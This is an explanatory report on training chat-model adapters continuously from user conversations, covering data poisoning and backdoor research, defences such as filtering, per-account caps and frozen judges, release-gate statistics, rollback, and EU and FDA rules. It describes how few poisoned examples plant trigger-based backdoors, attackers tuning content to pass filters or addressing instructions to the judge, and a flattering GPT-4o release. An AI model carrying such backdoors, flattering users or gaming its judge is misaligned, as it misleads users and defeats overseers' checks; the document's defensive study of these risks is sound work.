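*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. It studies backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they increased Llama's clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

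*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern for an attack that makes a model reveal its training data. In its tests, 100 poisoned examples worked about equally well among 2,500 examples and among 10,000. Attackers in these backdoor experiments could write whole training examples, which a chat user can't. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so later nights of training on honest users' chats might do the same.

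Adding ordinary data can even make poisoning stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to speak German had written the lists in response to prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

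With the poisoned lists alone, training can attribute their oddities to the task of listing numbers. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the oddities, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to link the new behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With the same clean data but only 50 poisoned examples, L is again 0.03. In the experiments, the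 model needed about 500 poisoned lists, however many clean ones there were.

The share of poisoned data does matter for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much pretraining on partly corrupted data worsened models' prediction of clean text, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every prompt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that misleading preference training by adding false data may take a large poisoned set.

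*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a result between the two. It proves that, for its own training method, the number of preferences an attacker must control grows with the square root of the dataset's size. If the dataset is 100 times as large, the attacker must control ten times as many preferences, so the share they must control falls to a tenth.

A developer with a large service can therefore expect some protection against a general loss of quality, but shouldn't count on it against a specific falsehood that no honest user discusses.

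### Filtering messages and replies

Screening can begin with a filter that reads each message together with the reply, because either can look harmless alone. Filters work best on openly hostile material. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), harmful compliance was on average 13 percentage points higher when an adapter updated on hostile messages during a chat than when it stayed frozen in the same chats. Screening the messages before the adapter updated caught them. Software can also search replies for known faults, such as the missing certificate check in the coding attack.

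If a filter catches 95% of poisoned examples, an attacker who needs 100 poisoned examples in the training data has to submit about 2,000. This is an obstacle, but the attacker can also learn what gets through. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes moderation as a game in which users adapt their content to pass the filter.

Plausible lies are harder to catch, because a filter would have to check whether the share price had fallen or whether an animal exists. The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment contained nothing visibly wrong, and a developer who trained a test model on the suspicious examples alone would have found no effect either.

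A rule against training on claims that the user supplied in the prompt would catch much of what Hillel and colleagues simulated, though they didn't test such a rule. It would also have kept the tweets that users dictated to Tay out of any training data. But it would throw away honest summaries, translations and edited letters, which are supposed to repeat what the user supplied.

Screening can remove much more than 2% of the honest data. In one test of *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combines text and images, a quarter of the examples were poisoned. The filter removed all of them, but it also removed a third of the clean examples. It can also miss small sets of poisoned examples, which are what a careful attacker would send. Even a filter with a low error rate is more likely to wrongly remove chats from nurses who ask about overdoses and programmers who test for break-ins,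 because they resemble attackers more than most users do.

### Capping each account's influence

A cap limits how many examples from one account can enter the training data. It also works against plausible lies, because nobody has to recognise the poisoned examples.

An attacker might want to place 100 ratings on a service where, each month, 9,000 users rate one reply, 900 rate five and 100 rate fifty.

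| Ratings kept per account per month | Honest ratings discarded | Accounts the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 1 |
| 50 | 0% | 2 |
| 10 | 22% | 10 |
| 5 | 24% | 20 |
| 1 | 46% | 100 |

Lowering the cap from ten to five doubles the attacker's work and discards almost no honest ratings here, but lowering it to one discards nearly half of them, including many from the service's most enthusiastic users. The cap has to cover a long period, because five ratings a night still add up to 150 in a month. It must also count replayed examples, or a single rating could enter the training data again every night.

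Capping the number of examples per account makes poisoning harder if the cap is applied before the filter. If the filter runs first and lets 5% of poisoned examples through, an account can submit 100 and fill its quota of five, so an attacker needs 20 accounts to get 100 poisoned examples into the training data. If the developer first picks five examples at random from each account and then filters them, an average of only 0.25 poisoned examples per account gets through, and the attacker needs 400 accounts.

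Researchers developed these caps mainly for privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes applying them either when preparing the data, by choosing at most b examples per user, or inside the training algorithm. For chats with several participants, *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that keeps a chat only if it fits within every participant's limit.

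Differentially private training sets a formal limit on how much each account can influence the model, but the limit weakens quickly when accounts work together. One account can multiply the probability of a training outcome by at most e^ε, while k accounts can multiply it by up to e^(kε). At ε = 0.1, the maximum factor is about 1.1 for one account and 148 for fifty. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that such training also makes models less useful, and how much depends heavily on the fine-tuning method.

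Caps do not help protect a personal adapter, because all its data comes from one account. They also depend on how hard it is to open new accounts, so a service that lets people chat without logging in can hardly use them.

### Requiring agreement across users

The developer can also require several users to support the same lesson before the adapter learns it. This would stop an attacker with one account from promoting an invented animal, because nobody else would mention it. An attacker with three accounts would defeat a three-user requirement, so the developer also needs other checks, such as whether the accounts are new or behave alike.

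The rule excludes rare lessons most often. Suppose users report an error independently of one another. If an average of one user a night reports it, at least three will do so on only 8% of nights. If the average is ten, at least three will do so on 99.7% of nights. The rule therefore keeps almost everything about common problems but discards most of what specialists contribute. A developer can reduce this loss by counting reports over a month, but the model will then learn more slowly.

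Another way to require agreement is to combine ratings so that extreme ones have limited influence. If four users score a reply 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and an attacker gives it 10, the average is 2.16 but the median is still 0.2. In earlier theoretical work, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can make the policy from an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater who disagrees with all the others gains influence by claiming a strong preference about something that no rater, including the dishonest one, cares about. The paper proposes estimating each rater's preferences separately, taking the median of each component across raters, and choosing a policy that does well even under a pessimistic reading of the data.

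They also prove that any method under which no rater can ever gain by lying must, in the worst case, do at least k times worse than the best policy for k raters. In voting theory, a rule with this property has to follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The median method avoids this by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature of its replies independently, within fixed limits. It also needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, and most chat users give hardly any.

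### Holding data back

Some poisoning becomes obvious only later, when a news story turns out to be false or the service closes a group of fake accounts. A developer who waits a week before training on a chat can still discard it if such evidence appears in the meantime. Once the adapter has been trained on the chat, removing its influence would mean retraining.

*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning image collections, used two to five confirmed poisoned images to find most of the rest. When given only two, it also removed roughly 200 clean images. A similar search may work on chats, but it could do worse because chats vary more than these images, and a poisoned chat may make a false factual claim that has no visible pattern.

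Holding chats for a week before training on them discards no honest data by itself, but it makes all the data older. In a loop that updates every five hours, a week-old chat comes from a policy about 34 versions back. Training then loses much of the benefit of on-policy data, including its protection against forgetting. A developer could delay only examples from new accounts or on subjects that suddenly become popular, though this would also delay honest users' reports of breaking news. Patient attackers can still poison the model if nobody discovers the falsehood before the week ends.

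### Keeping the judge out of reach

Poisoning the judge can do more damage than poisoning individual examples, because a corrupted judge will also accept bad replies in honest users' chats. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels used to train small reward models, choosing the labels that would do the most damage. The models became much worse at judging safety, especially at 5%, but their scores on ordinary chat stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

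Freezing the judge prevents this, as long as users' reactions never enter the judge's training data and the adapter in training doesn't affect the judge. OpenClaw-RL can use a copy of its own model as the judge, and if that copy includes the latest adapter, every successful poisoning also makes the judge less able to catch the next one. The developer should also keep the judge's instructions and scores private, because an attacker who can see the scores can keep trying until a reply passes.

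Attackers can still try to mislead a frozen judge. They can thank the model for a lie as warmly as an honest user would thank it for a good answer, or write instructions addressed to the judge. Freezing the judge discards no chats, but it also stops the judge from learning, and Wolf and colleagues found that fresh judgments keep a reward model more accurate as the policy changes. The developer can pay raters to label a sample of recent replies, which provides fresh judgments without letting users train the judge that scores their chats.

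## Scheduling, testing, releasing and undoing an update

A round of training can make the model worse even when the developer has screened the chats and kept the judge out of users' reach. Someone has to notice the problem, ideally before users do, and restore a version that worked. The time available for this depends on how often the adapter changes.

### After every reply

The fastest schedule trains on each exchange as soon as it ends, so the next reply comes from an updated adapter. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, measured the drawbacks of this schedule using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and a rank-8 adapter with about 1.1 million. The test used six reading-comprehension questions with answers recorded in advance, so that two setups would train on the same text.

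In the conventional setup, one machine generated replies and another trained the adapter. The training machine saved the text of the exchange, repeated the calculations behind the reply, updated the adapter, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter and the optimizer's running averages) and sent the adapter back. In the faster setup, the machine that generated the replies kept its intermediate results in memory and trained the adapter itself. This cut the total time for six 64-token replies by 32.5%, from 114 seconds to 77. For 16-token replies, the reduction was 33.2%. The two setups produced bit-for-bit identical adapters.

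But peak memory on the machine answering users rose from 3.04 to 16.06 GiB, because training needs intermediate results that a server normally discards. A busy service could have used that memory for other users' requests. The time saved would probably also be smaller compared with a trainer that processes a reply's tokens in parallel, which is possible when the whole reply is already available. Derehag's training machine processed them one at a time.

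Derehag measured only the resources an update uses, not whether it teaches the model anything useful. The answers to learn from were available immediately, whereas in a real chat the user's reaction comes later. If the server has freed the memory holding its earlier calculations by then, it has to repeat them after all.

The faster setup wrote no training log and no checkpoints, so nobody could later examine what the adapter had learned from or return to an earlier version. A developer who wants review and rollback has to add both, and the timings suggest that this takes little time. In the conventional setup, saving and rereading the text and writing the checkpoints took about one second out of 114. The six checkpoints totaled 79 megabytes, or about 13 megabytes each. At that size, one shared adapter updated every five hours would produce 23 gigabytes of checkpoints a year. A million personal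 adapters updated nightly would produce nearly 5 million gigabytes a year, so their operator would have to delete most of the old checkpoints, perhaps keeping the last seven nights and one from each earlier month.

Testing is much harder to fit in. Derehag's machine took about five seconds to read a prompt and write 64 tokens, so a safety test with 1,800 prompts would take about two and a half hours. Even a much faster server couldn't run one between two messages of a conversation. A developer could instead train a second copy of the adapter while users keep using the first. Derehag mentions a system called CoLLM that trains a second copy and then switches to it, and a developer could run the tests just before the switch.

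### While the user is away

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent during breaks in its use, because loading new weights briefly interrupts the service. Its scheduler starts training when the user's set sleeping hours begin, when the keyboard and mouse have been idle for 30 minutes, or when the user's calendar shows a meeting. If the user comes back early, the trainer saves its progress and pauses.

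MetaClaw also learns between these breaks, without changing any weights. A language model reads the agent's failed attempts and writes short instructions, such as "make a backup before changing a file". MetaClaw adds these to the agent's prompt immediately and trains the adapter later, once enough attempts have accumulated for reinforcement learning.

Rewards can go out of date if the agent's instructions change before training. If the agent loses points for failing to make a backup, and a new instruction fixes this an hour later, training on the old score that night would penalise the model for a problem it no longer has. MetaClaw therefore labels each attempt with the version of the instructions it used. When the instructions change, MetaClaw discards any earlier attempts still waiting for training.

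The stamp records the version of the instructions but not of the adapter, so attempts by an older adapter can stay in the queue as long as the instructions don't change. A developer who wants on-policy data would have to stamp the adapter's version too. Discarding old attempts might also prevent an agent whose instructions change every few hours from ever collecting enough to train on.

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. They wrote the questions themselves, and no real users took part. Some were multiple-choice questions about procedures, and others required the agent to edit or create files, which a program then checked. The table shows the results for the language model Kimi-K2.5.

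| Setup | Accuracy over 30 days | Accuracy over 14 days | File tasks passed over 30 days | File tasks passed over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 21.4% | 21.1% | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Written instructions | 28.3% | 26.9% | 2.0% | 33.8% |
| Written instructions and adapter training | 40.6% | 39.6% | 16.5% | 51.9% |

Adapter training therefore added more than the instructions did, though the researchers did not test adapter training alone. Adapter training also slightly lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, as the model shifted towards working with files. The researchers warn that gains of this size may not carry over to real use.

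The published algorithm puts the new weights into service as soon as training ends, without testing them. Kongsilp's loop did the same, and kept using adapters that had collapsed. A personal agent could easily test new weights first. If training finishes at 3 a.m. and the owner wakes at 7 a.m., there are four hours to do it.

### Every few hours

A service with users all over the world has no quiet hours, but it collects enough chats for a large update several times a day. Cursor's cycle takes about five hours and, unlike MetaClaw's, includes a release gate. Jackson and colleagues describe running each new version of Composer through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, and releasing it only if nothing has become significantly worse. They don't publish the size of the tests or the thresholds.

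They keep the cycle short mainly so that the data stays on-policy, or nearly so. Even then, the reward from live use is noisy and needs large batches. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A five-hour cycle suits Composer because users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours. Reactions will then be less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work. A developer gains little from a cycle much shorter than the time users need to tell whether a reply was good.

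### How many prompts a release gate needs

Most release tests compare how often two versions do something unwanted. If the old version gives harmful replies to a share p₁ of the test prompts and the new one to a share p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The two constants come from the normal distribution. The 1.645 makes the test wrongly block 5% of updates that change nothing, and the 0.842 makes it catch 80% of updates that cause a rise of the given size.

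| Rise in harmful replies | Test prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 1.1% | 128,000 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 6,100 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,800 |
| 1% to 5% | 220 |

A few dozen prompts are therefore enough to detect the worst failures, such as the 22-point rise that Cao and colleagues typically saw where harmless training data weakened refusals. But with 200 prompts per version, a gate would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% about four times out of five, and a developer might take the clean result as evidence of safety.

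Errors in marking the replies increase the number of prompts the test needs. If the automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, catching the same doubling takes about 4,300 prompts instead of 1,800. The developer can reduce the number of prompts per update by comparing every update with the same old version. Once the developer has measured that version with a very large test, testing each update takes only about 800 prompts.

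Averaging over different kinds of harm can hide a serious problem in one of them. For example, a test might have equal numbers of prompts on ten subjects, with harmful replies rising from 1% to 5% on one subject and staying at 1% on the rest. The overall rate rises only to 1.4%, and detecting that rise takes about 9,200 prompts. Testing each subject separately takes 220 prompts per subject, or 2,200 in total.

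### False alarms

Running ten separate tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. Releasing a new version every five hours makes about 1,750 versions a year, so a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate would block about 88 sound updates a year. Ten such tests with independent errors would block 40% of sound updates, or about 700 a year.

Most blocked updates may then be harmless. If one update in 100 doubles the rate of harmful replies, a single test with 1,800 prompts blocks about 14 harmful updates a year along with 87 harmless ones. Staff who investigate the blocked updates will find nothing wrong six times out of seven, and may start to approve them without checking.

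A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires a larger test. To block only one sound update in 1,000 and still catch 80% of updates that double the harm, the test needs about 4,600 prompts per version. Another option, which needs fewer prompts, is to repeat a failed test with new prompts and block the update only if it fails again. This leaves about four false alarms a year but catches only 64% of the updates that double the harm.

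Repeated attempts at passing are more dangerous. An adapter that doubles the harm has a 20% chance of passing each test, so it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. An automatic loop can cause this unintentionally if it keeps training a blocked adapter and tests it again five hours later. After a block, the next round of training should start from the last released adapter, and the developer should find out which chats caused the problem before using them again.

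The gate described so far releases an update unless there is evidence of harm, which favours release when the test is small. A developer can instead require evidence that the harm rate has not risen by more than, say, one percentage point. With about 2,100 prompts per version, an update that leaves the harm rate at 1% would pass 95% of the time, and one that raises it to 2% would pass 5% of the time. Under this rule, a smaller test would block more sound updates rather than let more harmful ones through.

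### Small steps past the gate

A gate that works as designed can still let a model drift if it compares each update only with the previous version. If the gate allows the rate of harmful replies to rise by 0.5 percentage points per update, and each update raises it by 0.1 points, every update passes. After 30 updates, or about six days at Cursor's pace, the rate has risen by 3 points, for instance from 1% to 4%.

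If the gate instead compares each update with a fixed version and allows the same 0.5 points, it blocks the sixth update. Detecting the effect of a single update in this example would take 128,000 prompts, but the total effect after ten updates is a full point, which 1,800 prompts are usually enough to detect. Drift therefore becomes easier to detect as it grows, but only if the gate compares updates with a fixed version rather than the previous one.

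The fixed version can be the base model or a later version that people have examined thoroughly. If a script replaces it after every successful release, the gate again compares each new version only with the previous release. Similarly, a KL penalty stops limiting total drift when the trainer resets the reference every night.

For skills that are supposed to improve, comparing an adapter only with the base model can miss a regression. An adapter that gains ten points at coding and then loses nine still scores higher than the base. The gate can catch this by also comparing the adapter's score on each skill with the best score from an earlier version.

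Test prompts also become less reliable over time. A developer who keeps fixing test failures will gradually fit the model to those prompts, and users may happen to send similar ones in the chats used for training. Part of the test should stay hidden from the people who adjust the training, and some prompts need replacing from time to time. The fixed version used for comparison must answer the new prompts too, or lower scores caused by harder prompts could be mistaken for a worse model.

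### Releasing to a few users first

Tests can cover only the problems people thought to test for. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o. In a staged release, the team first gives the new adapter to a small share of users and watches what it does, which limits the damage from problems the tests miss.

On a service that writes a million replies a day, 1% of users would receive about 2,100 replies in five hours. That is enough to notice many changes in behaviour. About 1,000 replies from each version would usually reveal a rise like the one in goodbyes on Meta's chatbot, from 0.72% to 2.0% of replies. Detecting the 28% increase in hearts would take about 180,000 replies from each version, because so few users react. (The true numbers are somewhat higher, because replies to the same user tend to resemble each other.)

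The developer can track the rates of refusals, clarifying questions, edits, failed tool calls and apologies, along with the length of replies. None of these is good or bad in itself, but a sudden change shows where to look, as the falling rate of edits did at Cursor. The developer should compare them with the same measures for other users at the same hour, since people ask different things on a Sunday night than on a Monday morning. Keeping a small group of users on the unchanged version for weeks can also show drift that no single release would reveal.

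Some harm takes longer than one update cycle to appear. If the trainer produces a new adapter every five hours and each one needs a day with a small group of users before everyone gets it, about five adapters will be in testing at once. The developer then has to give each adapter a separate group of users or release less often than the trainer runs.

A personal adapter has only one user, so an update can't be tried on a small group of users first. Instead, the server could have the old and new adapters answer some of that person's recent prompts and compare the results. The user should also be able to switch back to the old adapter.

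Monitoring 20 behaviours every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would produce 24 false alarms a day. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce about one every three weeks, which a small team can investigate.

When an alarm seems real, the developer should first stop training, so that the loop doesn't keep learning from the faulty adapter's replies, and then return users to the last adapter that behaved well. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o, long enough for almost five more updates at Cursor's pace.

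### Undoing one bad day

If the developer saved last week's adapter, returning to it is almost as simple as switching the adapter off altogether.

Removing one bad day's training while keeping the good days that followed is much harder. Subtracting that day's change from the current weights can make things worse. In a simplified example, each night's training moves a single weight halfway towards a target value set by that day's chats. The target is 0 for ordinary chats, and the weight starts there. One day, poisoned chats set the target to 10, so the weight moves to 5. Three ordinary nights then bring it down to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625. If the developer then subtracts the bad night's change of 5, the weight becomes −4.375, which is much further from 0 than before the repair.

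As with a deleted chat, the dependable way to undo a bad day's training is to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training on the remaining chats. This requires those chats, their scores, the order in which the trainer used them, and the training settings. The checkpoint also has to include the optimizer's running averages. If the developer restores only the adapter and keeps the current averages, the bad day will still partly affect the first new steps.

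Derehag's experiment suggests that such a repeat can be exact. The training machine worked from saved text, and all twelve updates Derehag checked matched those made directly in memory, bit for bit. However, both setups did the calculations in the same order on the same type of hardware. A different order or different hardware can change the rounding, so a developer should expect a close match rather than an exact one and run the release tests again.

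Repeating the training also takes time. If a loop updates the adapter every five hours and someone discovers the problem 20 days later, the loop has made 96 updates since. Repeating them at an hour of training each takes four days, and enough chats for another 19 updates arrive during that time. Meanwhile, users can use the adapter from before the bad day.

When repeating the training, the developer must also leave out later replies that the bad day influenced. Finding them requires data lineage, a record of where each adapter and training example came from. For each adapter, the record lists its parent adapter, the examples used to train it, the version of the judge and the test results. For each example, it lists the adapter that wrote the reply and every adapter later trained on it, including through replay. A developer who finds one poisoned chat can then look up the affected adapters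 and the replies they wrote. If there is no such record, the only safe choice is to discard everything produced since an adapter known to be good.

Rolling back the adapter may not be enough if the system also learns in other ways. An agent like MetaClaw may have written itself instructions based on a faulty adapter's failures, and these stay in its prompt until somebody restores the version of the instructions used with the earlier adapter.

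Keeping all this material conflicts with users' privacy, because repeating the training requires the original chats, which users may want deleted. One compromise is to train a new adapter from the base model every month, using only the past month's chats. No adapter then depends on earlier adapters or chats more than two months old, so the developer can delete anything older. The monthly rebuild also removes any change that the logs no longer support, although the new adapter would still learn flattery from a month of approved flattering replies.

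### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has rules about learning after release, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the Act's requirements.

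*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. This would clearly apply to a recruitment tool that trained each night on its own approved rankings. If the tool slightly favoured one group of applicants, those rankings would pass the preference on to the next adapter.

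These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems released before those dates fall under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify how many nightly updates would amount to a significant change.

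*Article 43*, also in the Commission's edition, requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Omnibus did not change this paragraph, and its postponement doesn't name the part of the Act that contains Article 43. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore seems to apply, although there is little to assess until the high-risk requirements take effect.

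CERRE's paper concludes that changes learned from users' interactions can qualify for this exception, provided they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Each update is compared with the assessed version, not the previous night's, so thirty small changes should count together. A provider might commit in advance to limits that can be checked, rather than just to "improve from feedback". For example, it could train only a rank-8 adapter on screened chats, and release it only while the rate of harmful replies stays within half a point of the assessed version's.

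CERRE asks whether retraining a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications counts as routine maintenance if it slightly changes how the tool treats different groups. It also describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarms. A planned update to the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second and neither has undergone a substantial modification on its own. Updating a chat model could cause the same problem in other software that depends on its replies.

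A business customer that trains its own adapter can also take on legal duties, because under the Act anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version. Staged releases may also be covered, since the Act exempts research and testing before release but not testing "in real-world conditions". CERRE considers it unclear how this applies to common practices such as A/B tests.

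Official help with these questions is still scarce. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification. By October 2026 only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plans providers must have for monitoring their systems after release.

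In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices that contain AI. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan must describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The 2024 edition divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and states that its recommendations are not legally binding.

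The scheme covers devices that update themselves automatically, which the National Law Review notes is also called continuous learning. But Healthcare Dive reports that the planned changes must be specific enough to verify and must keep the device within its intended use. A model that keeps learning whatever users reward would have trouble meeting the first condition, because its developer can describe the training method in advance but not what the model will learn.

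### A checklist for judging a live-training system

- How long does a new adapter wait before users get it, and which tests does it have to pass in that time?
- How many prompts does each safety test use, and how small a rise in harmful replies would it usually catch?
- Which fixed version do the tests compare against, and who can replace it?
- After a failed test, does training continue from the blocked adapter or from the last released one?
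- Which behaviours does the developer count in live replies, apart from users' approval, and what level of change stops a release?
- If someone finds a poisoned chat from three weeks ago, can the developer list every adapter trained on it and every reply those adapters wrote?
- How quickly can the developer stop training and restore the last good adapter, and has anyone practised it?
- How far back do the checkpoints and logs go, and does that fit with what users have been told about deleting their chats?
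- Has the developer written down which changes the system may make without a new assessment?
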